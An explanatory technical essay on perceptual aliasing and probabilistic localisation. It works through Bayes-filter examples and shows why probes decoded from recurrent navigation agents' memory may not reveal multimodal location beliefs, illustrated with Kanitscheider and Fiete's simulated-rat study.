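# Decoding position uncertainty from the memory of navigation agents in places that look alike

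## Places that look alike, and what a belief about location is

An agent, whether a robot, an animal or a character in a simulation, finds its way through a building partly by sensing and partly by remembering. Sensing alone often fails. Suppose the fourth and seventh floors of an office block have the same corridor, with the same carpet and the same doors at the same spacing. If a robot is switched on halfway along one of them, its camera image fits both floors equally well, and a sharper camera would not help. This problem, in which different places produce the same observation, is called perceptual aliasing. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, used the term a little more widely, for any case in which an agent's internal state does not distinguish between different states of the world, including when the agent is attending to the wrong object.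 Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, apply it to places and count it among the main causes of failure in robots that build maps as they travel.

The corridor robot also faces partial observability, which means its current observation does not determine the state of the world (here, the robot's location). Suppose its charger is out of sight, to the left on the fourth floor and to the right on the seventh. A robot that chooses its action from the latest image alone must turn the same way on both floors, so it goes the wrong way on one of them. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) call this strategy "hardly a promising approach" in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Choosing at random does somewhat better, because the robot won't repeat the same mistake forever. To do well, it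 needs memory of what it has seen and done.

Researchers have trained neural networks to navigate under these conditions, then tried to recover the agent's location, its uncertainty about that location, or a map from the numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. It is hard to establish whether those numbers can represent both corridors as possible locations at once, with the right probability for each. It helps to work out the right probabilities first.

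### The belief and its update

Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth. A belief can express this uncertainty, which a single best guess cannot. It is a probability distribution over where the agent may be, given everything it has observed and done. A belief is multimodal when it has two or more separate peaks, one for each plausible location.

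The belief has a useful property, which is that it makes the rest of the history redundant. Once an agent has the correct belief, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, no further detail about its past actions or observations would improve its estimate of the current state. The agent can therefore throw the history away and update the belief one step at a time:

b′(x′) ∝ O(o | x′) Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x)

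Here b(x) is the probability of being at location x before the agent takes action a and receives observation o, and b′(x′) is the probability of being at x′ afterward. T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a carries the agent from x to x′, and O(o | x′) is the probability of observing o at x′. The sum runs over every place the agent might have come from. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent computes the right-hand side for every location, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

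This calculation is the ideal filter, which roboticists call the Bayes filter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) starts from it before moving on to approximations. The filter is ideal only relative to T and O, which somebody has to supply. In *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011) describe how this caused problems for tour-guide robots in museums. The basic method assumes that only the robot's location systematically affects its sensor readings, but crowds of visitors standing in front of the sensors affected them too. Their system had to discard readings that probably came from people.

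### Six cells and three doors

Fox and colleagues introduce the method with a robot that rolls along a wall, senses a door, moves a metre and senses a door again. In a version small enough to check every number, six cells form a ring, numbered clockwise, with doors at cells 1, 3 and 4. The agent knows this layout but not its starting cell, so it initially assigns each cell a probability of 1/6. Its sensor correctly reads "door" or "no door" 90% of the time, and each step clockwise moves it exactly one cell.

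| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Sensor reports a door | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| One step clockwise | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| Then a second door | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.686 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Or instead no door | 0.005 | 0.445 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.445 | 0.049 |

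The first reading multiplies the probabilities of the three door cells by 0.9 and those of the other three cells by 0.1. Dividing by the total then gives each door cell 0.30 and each other cell 0.033. A good location memory has to hold all three peaks, since nothing yet favours one door over another. It should also keep the small probabilities. If the agent treated its sensor as perfect and set them to zero, one false reading could rule out the true cell for good.

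The step clockwise moves each probability to the next cell without changing its value. The old peaks at 1, 3 and 4 are now at 2, 4 and 5. Of these, only cell 4 has a door, so a second door reading raises its probability to about 0.69. Cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 get about 0.076 each, and cell 6 about 0.008. If the memory had left the peaks at 1, 3 and 4, the same reading would have put about 0.33 on each of those cells, and the agent would have become surer that it was at a door but learned nothing about which one.

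If the second reading is "no door", the probability of cell 4 falls from 0.30 to about 0.05, because that cell has a door and the sensor did not report one. Cells 2 and 5 rise to about 0.45 each, which leaves a belief with two main peaks on opposite sides of the ring. One more step clockwise would separate them, since it leads from cell 2 to a door and from cell 5 to a blank wall. A good memory must reweight its hypotheses when an expected landmark is absent as well as when a landmark is seen.

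Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent becomes more certain of its location by not seeing a goal. Four cells stand in a row. The third is a recognisable goal, and the others look the same. The agent starts with equal probability on cells 1, 2 and 4, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It moves east twice without seeing the goal. The probability that it is in cell 4 rises from 0.333 to 0.450 after the first move and to 0.736 after the second.

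The last two rows of the table also show that a summary number can hide an important difference between beliefs. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, with zero meaning certainty. It is 1.56 bits for the belief with one strong peak at cell 4 and 1.55 bits for the belief split between cells 2 and 5. These values are nearly the same, even though an agent with the first belief has a good guess to act on and an agent with the second must choose between two about equally likely cells.

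### Cheaper ways to keep track

Path integration means estimating position by adding up one's own movements. Animals rely mainly on it when landmarks are missing, according to *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, and it suits short journeys because the errors accumulate. If each step around the ring failed one time in ten and left the agent where it was, a count of ten steps would give the right displacement only about 35% of the time. Landmarks can reset the accumulated error, as *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease* describes. A tracker that keeps one location estimate and corrects it at landmarks is a single-hypothesis filter. It can work very well from a known start, but if the start is unknown, path integration gives only the agent's displacement from it, so an agent in one of two identical corridors could still be in either.

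Movement information helps a network learn from ambiguous views. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, trained a network to predict its next camera image while pushing its internal state to follow a trajectory computed by a separate path-integration module. In a simulated environment with heavy aliasing, the error in the predicted image fell by 41.8%, but the error in the position that a downstream predictor read from the network fell by only 14.1%. Prediction of the next view and knowledge of location evidently don't have to improve at the same rate.

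A particle filter stays closer to the ideal calculation. It approximates the belief with many guesses, called particles, each a single definite location. *Particle Filters in Robotics* (Thrun, 2013) describes the basic algorithm, which draws particles from the starting distribution, moves each one according to the motion model, and then draws a new set with replacement, choosing particles in proportion to how well each fits the latest observation. As the number of particles grows, their distribution converges on the correct belief. In Thrun's illustration, the particles form roughly two clumps while a robot drives along a symmetric corridor, and collapse to one when the robot enters an office unlike the others.

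The weak point is the redrawing, which can discard the true hypothesis. With 60 particles on the six-cell ring, the second door would leave about 41 at cell 4 and, on average, half a particle at cell 6. Often cell 6 would have none, even if the agent was really there. Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*, mention this risk when choosing the number of particles. They tried between 50 and 2,000 and found that most of the improvement in accuracy came below 200.

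The same work includes a real case of aliasing indoors. Before running their own filter, Quemada-Torres and colleagues chose a stretch of a recorded route where matching single images against a stored map returned none of the right places. Image matching repeatedly jumped to a similar-looking part of the building, while the particle filter stayed close to the true position throughout. This is good evidence for the value of history but weaker evidence for the value of multimodal beliefs, because the filter had tracked the robot since the start of the route and carried an already favoured hypothesis through the ambiguous stretch. Starting the filter in the middle of that stretch, with no earlier position estimate, would have been a harder test.

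### Memory in a network, and how to read it

In all of these filters the designer decides what the stored numbers mean. Chaplot, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov, in *Active Neural Localization*, keep that arrangement inside a learned system: their agent stores one probability for each position and heading on a known map, and anyone can look the belief up. A recurrent neural network offers no such convenience. Its memory is a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers h that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list, the new observation and the last action:

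hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Like the belief update, this formula combines an old summary with new evidence to produce a new summary. But training sets the function f, and the formula doesn't require h to be a probability distribution or even to concern location. A network that can earn its reward by following the left-hand wall may gain little from encoding which corridor it is in.

Papers use the word "belief" for different things. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, call the vector a belief state, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, similarly describe compressing an agent's history into a "belief state". For Kaelbling and colleagues, the belief is the distribution over places. It is safer to call the vector "memory" and not to assume that it contains a belief until this has been shown.

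The usual way to look for a belief about location in an agent's memory is to train a decoder, which many papers call a probe. The experimenter runs the trained agent, records its memory and true location at each step, and trains a separate model to predict the location from the memory. The agent's network is frozen, so training the decoder cannot change it. Guo and colleagues achieve the same separation by stopping the decoder's training signal before it reaches the memory, and they use such decoders in several simulated worlds, including a pair of identical hallways. Without this separation, the memory might come to hold location only because the decoder was trained to predict it. A decoder typically outputs a probability for every cell, which looks like a belief but is the decoder's estimate rather than a direct readout of the agent's.

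### Where the agent is, and how the place is laid out

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows the map. The agent on the ring knew where the doors were, but not which cell it was in. An agent in a new building is uncertain about both the layout and its own position, and each uncertainty affects the other.

Suppose that the ring has one of two layouts, equally likely at first: doors at cells 1, 3 and 4 as before, or doors at cells 1, 3 and 5. The agent again sees a door, steps clockwise and sees another. Only the first layout has two doors side by side, so its probability rises to about 0.69 (by coincidence, the same figure as cell 4 had earlier). If the first layout is real, the agent is probably at cell 4. If the second is real, the two readings cancel out and all six cells are equally likely. Averaging over the two layouts, weighted by their probabilities, gives cell 4 a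 probability of 0.52. The observations are the same as before, so the drop from 0.69 comes entirely from uncertainty about where the doors are.

The second layout looks the same after a turn of two cells, so the agent can never tell from walking and sensing which of the three doors it is standing at. The correct memory there stays uncertain permanently, and a network that settled on one door would be making a mistake even if that door happened to be the right one.

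Robots that must estimate their location and build a map at the same time have to decide whether two features seen at different times are the same physical thing, which Thrun calls the data association problem. In the office block, the robot must decide whether it has come back to a corridor it already knows or has found a second one just like it, and so whether its map should have one corridor or two. Lajoie and colleagues point out that false matches tend to agree with one another, because a whole stretch of one corridor resembles a whole stretch of the other, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. A particle filter can address this ambiguity by giving each particle its own path and map, as in the FastSLAM algorithm that Thrun describes, which keeps each guess about location with a guess about layout.

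The agent's location and the building's layout are easy to confuse in decoding experiments. An agent trained for a long time in one fixed building can store the floor plan in its network's weights, so its memory needs to supply only its location. The decoder can learn the floor plan too. Guo and colleagues suspected something similar when their decoder accurately located objects in a room where they never moved, probably because it had memorised their positions rather than read them from the agent's memory. If the building changes between episodes, neither the agent's weights nor the decoder can store the floor plan in advance, so anything the decoder recovers about the layout must come from what the agent has encountered since it arrived.

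## What a location distribution decoded from memory can show

A decoder trained on true locations estimates where an agent with a given memory is likely to be. Memories with quite different contents can lead to the same estimate. If the decoder gives each of two identical hallways a probability of 0.5, the agent's memory therefore doesn't necessarily represent both hallways as possible locations. Some decoders also cannot output two peaks, whatever the memory contains.

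### Coordinates give an average, cells give peaks

If the two hallways are side by side, 10 metres apart, the sideways coordinate can be set to 0 in hallway A and 10 in hallway B. The agent is halfway along one of them, with no evidence of which. A decoder that outputs coordinates usually trains on squared error, the square of the distance between its output and the true position. If it outputs 0, its error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which averages 50. If it outputs 5, its error is always 25. The output with the lowest average error is therefore 5 metres, which is inside the wall between the hallways.

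The same happens with any distribution. Among all the occasions on which the memory has the same contents, let the true coordinate have mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared error of an answer c is then

(c − μ)² + σ²

and it is smallest at c = μ. *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (2011) warns that the mean of a distribution with several peaks can be very improbable, or even a value that never occurs. Uneven odds make the problem harder to notice. If the agent is in hallway A with probability 0.8, the best answer is 2 metres, which looks like a slightly inaccurate fix on A and gives no hint of B. None of this counts against the memory, which may hold both hallways perfectly well.

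A decoder that outputs a probability for every cell of a grid can show both peaks, even though it also learns an average. According to *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), networks trained on squared error and networks trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories, both approach the average of their targets. The target for a cell decoder is a list with a 1 for the true cell and a 0 for every other cell. If half of these lists have the 1 in hallway A and half have it in hallway B, their average has 0.5 on each. A mixture density network can also show both peaks while keeping coordinates, because it outputs several bell-shaped bumps, each with its own centre, width and weight, and can place one in each hallway.

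### The three parts of the loss

A cell decoder's loss on one step is −log q(X|h), where X is the agent's true cell, h is the agent's memory and q(x|h) is the probability the decoder gives cell x. This log loss is zero when the decoder gives the true cell a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

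Let η stand for the agent's history, as it does in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* by Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022). The correct belief is p(x|η). The best estimate that anyone could make from the memory alone is p(x|h). Inserting both into the loss gives

−log q(X|h) = −log p(X|η) + log [p(X|η) / p(X|h)] + log [p(X|h) / q(X|h)]

since the added terms cancel. Averaging over many episodes turns this into

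E[−log q(X|h)] = H(X|η) + I(X;η|h) + E[KL(p(x|h) ‖ q(x|h))]

H(X|η) is the average entropy of the correct belief, which is the ambiguity the world leaves. An ideal filter would have it too.

The conditional mutual information I(X;η|h) measures how much more someone who has the memory h would learn about the location X from the full history η. This is the information about location that the memory has dropped. Because the network computes h from η, h adds nothing once η is known. The middle logarithm therefore averages to H(X|h) − H(X|η), the extra uncertainty of someone who has only the memory.

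The last term is the decoder's error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. This error will be large if the decoder has too little training data or is too simple to extract what the memory contains.

The spread of a decoded location distribution can come from ambiguity in the agent's observations, information its memory dropped, or decoder error. Only the ambiguity is uncertainty the agent should have, but the distribution doesn't show how much of the spread comes from each source. Even with a perfect decoder, the distribution's average entropy is the ambiguity plus the dropped information. Where the current observation settles the location, the ambiguity is zero, so any spread must come from the memory or the decoder. This is the case for the language model that Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026)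 placed in a fully visible grid in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*.

### Three memories that decode alike

Return to the hallways, which follow a test world built by Guo and colleagues. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability and finds out which only when it reaches the exit. Assume it always knows how far along it has come, so that the hallway is the only thing in doubt. Before any cue the correct belief is 50/50, and the lowest possible loss is

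−½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = ln 2 = 0.693 nats

If an agent is equally likely to be in either of two hallways and its history contains nothing about which one, no memory or decoder can achieve an average log loss below 0.693 nats. A decoder that always gave hallway A a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.204 nats, and the additional 0.511 would be entirely the decoder's error.

Three hypothetical agents have different kinds of memory. The first has a weighted memory, which assigns each hallway a probability of 0.5. The second has a blank memory, which records the distance travelled but nothing about hallways. The third has a committed memory, which places the agent in hallway A without any evidence.

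A well-trained decoder outputs 50/50 for all three memories. For the weighted memory, this matches the stored contents. For the blank memory, it is the base rate the decoder learned from its training data. For the committed memory, the output is 50/50 because the decoder was trained on true locations. The agent was actually in A in only half of the episodes in which the memory contained "hallway A", so the decoder learned that this entry doesn't help predict the location. It would learn the same if the agent settled on A in some episodes and B in others, as long as the choice was unrelated to the agent's true location.

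All three agents reach the minimum loss of 0.693 nats, with no dropped information and no decoder error. Two decoded peaks therefore do not prove that an agent stores two hypotheses, and a better decoder would not help. To find out, the experimenter has to change what the agent encounters or observe what it does.

### Later cues and unequal odds

The simplest check is to decode after the agent has seen a cue that distinguishes the hallways. Suppose hallway A has a red exit door and hallway B a blue one. Once the agent has passed the red door, the correct belief puts all the probability on A. A blank memory still decodes as 50/50, with a loss of 0.693 nats, but all of that loss now comes from information the memory dropped. A decoded distribution that favours A therefore rules out a memory that never records the hallway. The door should be out of view during decoding, since otherwise the decoder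 may be picking up the colour from the latest image.

This test reveals little about what the memory held earlier. A red door identifies hallway A whatever the agent had stored before, so an agent committed to hallway B can switch when it sees the door. It could even have stored nothing about hallways until then. A single-hypothesis filter that corrects itself at landmarks also produces a sharp collapse from two decoded peaks to one, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the agent was updating a belief over both hallways.

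Partial evidence is more revealing. Suppose the agent passes a worn sign that points to the correct hallway 80% of the time. After a sign for A, the agent should believe there is an 80% chance it is in A and a 20% chance it is in B, and the reverse after a sign for B. The odds need to depend on something that varies between episodes, because if the agent instead started in hallway A in 80% of all episodes, the decoder would learn that base rate and output 80/20 even from a blank memory.

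If the decoded odds follow the sign, the memory is neither blank nor committed to a guess that never changes. But it could still store only one guess, the hallway that the latest sign pointed to. That guess is right 80% of the time, so the decoder gives it a probability of 0.8 even though the memory contains no odds.

The difference appears when there is a second sign, independent of the first and equally reliable. If both signs point to A, the evidence favours A by 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 to 1. Conflicting signs cancel out. The table gives the probability that a perfect decoder would assign to hallway A from each memory.

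| Memory | No sign yet | Sign for A | Two signs for A | Sign for A, then B | Past the red door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Latest sign only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Blank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Committed, never revised | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weighted memory and the latest-sign memory differ only in the two columns with two signs. Decoding location therefore could not distinguish them in an experiment where the agent received at most one partial cue before the exit.

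### Calibration

A decoder is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the agent should be in hallway A on about 80% of the steps where the decoder gives A a probability of 0.8. To test calibration over a whole map, an experimenter can take the most probable cells until their probabilities add up to 95%, then check whether the agent is inside that region 95% of the time. The test still works when the belief is split between two hallways and the region has two separate pieces.

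Decoders often fail this check. In *Calibrating Bayesian decoders of neural spiking activity*, Wei, Tajik Mansouri and colleagues tested decoders on recordings from animal brains, including rat recordings from which they decoded position. With a standard decoder, regions that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 70% of the time for a monkey's reaching direction, 51% for the direction of a moving pattern it was shown, and 31% for the identity of a picture shown to a mouse. The decoder treated the neurons as independent although their activity rose and fell together, so it counted partly shared evidence as separate. Using more neurons made the estimates more accurate but worsened the overconfidence. A decoded peak may therefore be narrow because of the decoder, not because the agent is certain of its position.

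Good calibration removes that worry but not the bigger one, that the forecast may be uninformative. Every row of the table above is perfectly calibrated, including the blank memory, which always gives 0.5. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes the same point with two equally common cases, one where an event has a probability of 0.9 and one where it has a probability of 0.1. A forecast of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time overall, but its log loss is 0.368 nats higher than if it gave the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this excess the grouping loss, because the forecast groups together cases whose true probabilities differ.

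Recalibration adjusts a decoder's probabilities after training, using held-out data. In the three-part split, it can reduce only the decoder's own error, and not always all of it. Part of that error is miscalibration, which recalibration can reduce. The rest comes from information in the memory that never reached the decoder's output, and adjusting the output cannot recover it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that only a forecast that retains more information can reduce this kind of loss.

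### Comparison with filters

Checking whether the decoded distribution has the right spread requires the correct belief. In a simulation with known rules, the ideal filter provides this belief at every step, and a particle filter can approximate it when there are too many locations for an exact calculation. The average KL divergence from the correct belief to the decoded distribution equals the information about location that the memory has dropped plus the decoder's error. A better decoder reduces only this error, so the smallest divergence that any decoder achieves is an upper limit on the dropped information.

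It is best to compare whole distributions, not just the most likely cells. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ideal filter's best guess as its reference, since no other rule has a lower error rate. This benchmark is sound but can miss a lot. After two signs, the ideal filter's best guess is wrong 20% of the time: 4% from agreeing signs that are both wrong, and 16% from conflicting signs, where the guess is random. The latest-sign memory is also wrong 20% of the time. But the ideal filter's log loss is 0.374 nats and the latest-sign memory's is 0.500, so log loss detects a difference in stored odds that the error rate misses.

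If the decoded distribution matches the ideal filter's, the memory has kept the relevant evidence, but it doesn't necessarily contain probabilities. An agent that stored only a list of the signs it had passed would also match, because the decoder could work out the probabilities from the list. Lambrechts and colleagues compare memory with the belief directly by estimating their mutual information, but a list of signs would score well on that measure too. An untrained network can carry traces of its inputs, so the decoder should do better on a trained network's memory than on that of an untrained network of the same design. Running the same decoder on the raw history shows how much of the calculation it can do on its own.

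A further test could distinguish a memory that stores a list of signs from one that stores a belief about location. In this small world, the belief depends only on the number of A signs minus the number of B signs. A memory that keeps this tally returns to zero after one A sign and one B sign, the same state as before any sign. A decoder trained only on episodes with no sign or one sign should then correctly decode the conflicting signs as 50/50 without further training. If the memory stores a list, the conflicting signs produce a state that was absent from the decoder's training data, so there is no particular reason to expect the correct answer.

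The network's performance can be compared with that of an ideal filter, as the upper standard, and a filter that tracks only one hypothesis, as the lower one. If the single-hypothesis filter does the task as well as the network, given the same observations and movements, then the network's success is no evidence that it tracks several hypotheses. The task must therefore be one in which tracking several hypotheses improves performance. With one or two signs, no strategy is more accurate than following the latest sign. With three, following the latest sign still succeeds 80% of the time, but a filter that weighs all three succeeds 89.6% of the time. A network that comes close to 89.6% can't be relying on the latest sign alone.

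Even that result rules out only the specific tracker used in the comparison. A tracker that kept a single guess and a confidence score could also reach 89.6% by counting signs for and against its guess, because with two hallways the guess and score together specify the full belief. With three or more hallways they don't, because the score doesn't indicate which hallway is second most likely. Worlds with several lookalike places are therefore a much stronger test than worlds with only two.

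### Whether the agent uses what the decoder finds

A memory can contain a well-weighted belief that doesn't influence what the agent does. The agent's behaviour can show whether the weights matter. Suppose a wrong turn wastes ten steps, and walking to the exit to check the door's colour takes two. After conflicting signs, turning at once wastes five steps on average, so the agent should check first. After two agreeing signs, the expected waste is only about 0.6 steps, so the agent should turn without checking. An agent that checks only in the first situation must have a memory that distinguishes the two. A memory that holds only the latest sign is the same after B then A as after A then A, so it could not produce this behaviour.

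The experimenter can go further and change the memory. Suppose an agent's memory in an episode with conflicting signs is replaced with one from an episode where the signs agree. If the agent then stops checking, something in the new memory controls that choice. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) ask for something similar in brains. Their criteria include functionality as well as sensitivity, specificity and invariance.

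*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports a full version of this test outside navigation. Language models recommended flights to a user with hidden preferences about features such as price and departure time, and received the user's choice after each round. One model was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's true choices. Decoders recovered beliefs about the preferences from both models, though the first model's beliefs were closer to the ideal assistant's. The researchers then blended a pattern typical of one strong preference into each model's internal activity, and checked whether the recommendation changed in exactly the cases where the ideal assistant's would.

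The model trained on the ideal assistant responded correctly 77% of the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to cases where the answer should change and cases where it shouldn't. The other model scored 52%, close to chance. A random pattern of the same size barely affected the answers, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. In the upper layers of the first model, the belief could still be decoded but editing it no longer had any effect, so the recommendation didn't depend on the belief there, at least not in a form the edit could reach.

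A successful edit shows that the model uses the decoded information. A failed edit is harder to interpret. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw no effect when they edited a single layer at a single point in the text. They got their result only by editing eight layers over 33 consecutive tokens, the small pieces of text that the model processes. If they had stopped at the smaller edit, they would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use its belief.

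## Finding one's place by touch in a featureless enclosure

A rat exploring a dark pen with smooth walls can judge its location only from a rough sense of its own movement and an occasional touch of a wall. Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems*, trained a recurrent network on a simulated version of this problem. They compared it with a particle filter and a single-hypothesis filter, which makes the study a good standard for judging later ones.

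Each enclosure is a random polygon with ten corners. When the simulated rat touches a wall, it senses its distance and angle to the wall, both with some error. Many points along the boundary can produce the same signal. *Making our way through the world* (Kanitscheider and Fiete, 2017), a later review by the same researchers, groups extended boundaries with repeated doors in a hallway as cues that fit several places at once.

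A simpler enclosure shows how a series of touches can still narrow down the rat's location. Suppose the rat is in a rectangle 2 metres by 1 metre and doesn't know which way it is facing. It touches a wall, turns round and walks straight for 1 metre before it touches another. It must have crossed the short way, so it could be anywhere along either long wall, and the correct belief is two long strips. The rat then turns right and follows the wall to a corner, which shrinks each strip to a point and leaves two peaks at diagonally opposite corners. The rat can't tell which of the two corners it is in by walking further, because a rectangle is the same after half a turn. An irregular ten-sided enclosure has no such symmetry, so enough contacts should leave one peak.

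In *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness* (2012), the basis for Kanitscheider and Fiete's noise levels, Cheung, Ball and colleagues simulated rats in a round arena 76 cm across. Path integration alone fell to chance within about three minutes. A particle filter that combined movement, wall contacts and the arena's shape stayed above chance on average for all 48 minutes. Wall contacts alone never beat chance, but this depends on the score, which was based on the average squared distance between the believed positions and the true one. For a rat at the wall of a round arena of radius R, a belief spread evenly over the whole floor has an average squared distance of 1.5R². For a belief spread evenly around the wall, the average is 2R², a third more, even though this belief correctly rules out the interior.

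### The network and its three tasks

The network's memory consists of 256 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, whose learned gates control what they store, keep and pass on. At each step the network receives noisy readings of speed and change in heading, plus distance and angle if the rat is touching a wall. Two outputs, each a weighted sum of the LSTM units' activity, estimate the rat's coordinates. Kanitscheider and Fiete trained the whole network to reduce the squared distance between this estimate and the true location.

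| Task | Enclosure | Starting point | Training trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar enclosure | Same in every trial | Random, unknown | 5,000 |
| Novel enclosures | New in every trial | Location measured from here | 300,000 |
| 100 familiar enclosures | One of 100, not identified | Fixed, known | 250,000 |

Agents without sight that learn from reward alone may or may not come to store their location, but this network had to, because every training step supplied the true location as the target. Finding the location in its memory is therefore not a discovery. The rat also walks at random, so it makes no choices that could reveal whether it acts on its uncertainty. The informative results are how accurate the estimates were and what the memory contained that the network wasn't directly trained to store.

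### One familiar enclosure

On 1,000 new trials in the familiar enclosure, the network's average error fell sharply over about the first five wall contacts. The network matched a particle filter with 1,000 particles in both the fall in error and the final error. The filter used the same noisy readings and the exact wall coordinates. Path integration alone gave far larger errors.

The single-hypothesis filter corrected its one estimate at each contact, using the shape of the enclosure. Kanitscheider and Fiete intended it as a simplified version of brain models in which a single bump of neural activity marks the animal's position. It partly corrected for the unknown start, but its error then rose steadily and stayed far above that of the network and the particle filter.

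Kanitscheider and Fiete reasoned that if the network was tracking probabilities, its memory should also show how uncertain the location was. They summarised the particle filter's belief at each step by its three covariance terms. With μₓ and μᵧ as the mean coordinates, these are

Cₓₓ = E[(x − μₓ)²], Cᵧᵧ = E[(y − μᵧ)²], Cₓᵧ = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)]

The first two measure the spread along each axis. The third measures whether errors in x and y go together, as they do when the belief is stretched diagonally. A linear regression could predict all three from the activity of the hidden units, including on data not used to fit it.

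This is good evidence that the memory contains more than a location estimate. The network outputs a single point, and the covariances were never a training target. They are useful for the task, though. Suppose Cₓₓ and Cᵧᵧ are both 100 cm² and Cₓᵧ is 80 cm², and a precise contact with a wall shows that the y estimate is 10 cm too low. The best correction to x is then

(Cₓᵧ / Cᵧᵧ) × 10 cm = 8 cm

even though the wall gave no direct information about x. The correction cuts the typical error in x from 10 cm to 6 cm. A tracker that stored only a location would have no basis for making it.

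However, covariance can't show how many peaks a belief has. A belief might have two equal peaks, 30 cm to either side of some point, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm in both directions. Its variance from left to right is 30² + 5² = 925 cm². A single elongated peak centred on the same point, with a standard deviation of 30.4 cm from left to right and 5 cm from front to back, has the same mean and the same three covariance terms. The probability that the rat is within 10 cm of the midpoint, measured from left to right, is about 26% under the elongated belief but only about 1 in 30,000 under the two-peaked one.

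The weights of the hypotheses also can't be recovered from the covariance. Two equally probable peaks 60 cm apart have the same variance as two peaks 75 cm apart with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, if all the peaks are equally wide. So even a perfect prediction of the covariances would not show that the memory held two locations or the right odds between them.

The omission matters in this task because a mean and a covariance describe the particle filter's beliefs badly. Those beliefs were often stretched into arcs and often had several peaks. Cheung and colleagues saw similar shapes in their round arena, where the particles tended to form a crescent along the wall and their mean often fell in or near the crescent's hollow.

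### What the single-hypothesis filter rules out

The evidence that the network tracked several possible locations therefore comes from its performance. The correct belief often had several peaks, a tracker that kept only one estimate did much worse than the particle filter, and the network did about as well as the particle filter. To estimate its location correctly after the next contact, the network must have kept track of the alternatives which that contact might confirm.

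Suppose a contact rules out everything to the left of the midpoint in the two beliefs with identical covariances. The mean of the two-peaked belief moves 30 cm to the right, while the mean of the elongated belief moves only 24 cm. A memory that kept only the mean and covariance would give the same answer for both, so it would sometimes be wrong by several centimetres. To match the ideal filter after every possible sequence of contacts, a network would have to distinguish the two beliefs.

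Kanitscheider and Fiete's comparison is looser because it uses average error over many trials, which can match closely even if the network handles some ambiguous cases poorly. The gap could also have another cause, since the single-hypothesis filter lacks any measure of uncertainty as well as alternative locations. Without that measure, it can't make corrections like the 8 cm one above, so the steady rise in its error could come from poor corrections as well as from having settled on the wrong place.

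The missing control is an intermediate filter with one peak and a covariance, such as a Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics. If it performed much worse than the network on the same trials, the case for several location hypotheses would be much stronger. If it came close, the network's success would require only one location and a good error estimate. Filters limited to two or three hypotheses could then show how many are needed.

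The comparison rules out the tracker that Kanitscheider and Fiete built, and with it the idea that the network simply integrates its movements and resets at walls. Together with the covariance result, it makes a multimodal belief plausible but doesn't show one. A more direct test would have been to decode a probability for every cell of the enclosure from the frozen memory and compare the result with the particle filter's belief. Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, later used a network whose outputs could show peaks at two locations.

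### One hundred candidate enclosures

The task with 100 familiar enclosures shows several hypotheses more directly, though they are about which enclosure the rat is in. The rat starts from a known point, so at first its location is fairly certain but the layout isn't. The location error grows as path integration drifts, then falls after a few contacts as the network identifies the enclosure and can use its walls to correct the error. From then on, the error matches that of a particle filter given the correct geometry from the start. Within 200 seconds, the network identifies the enclosure almost every time.

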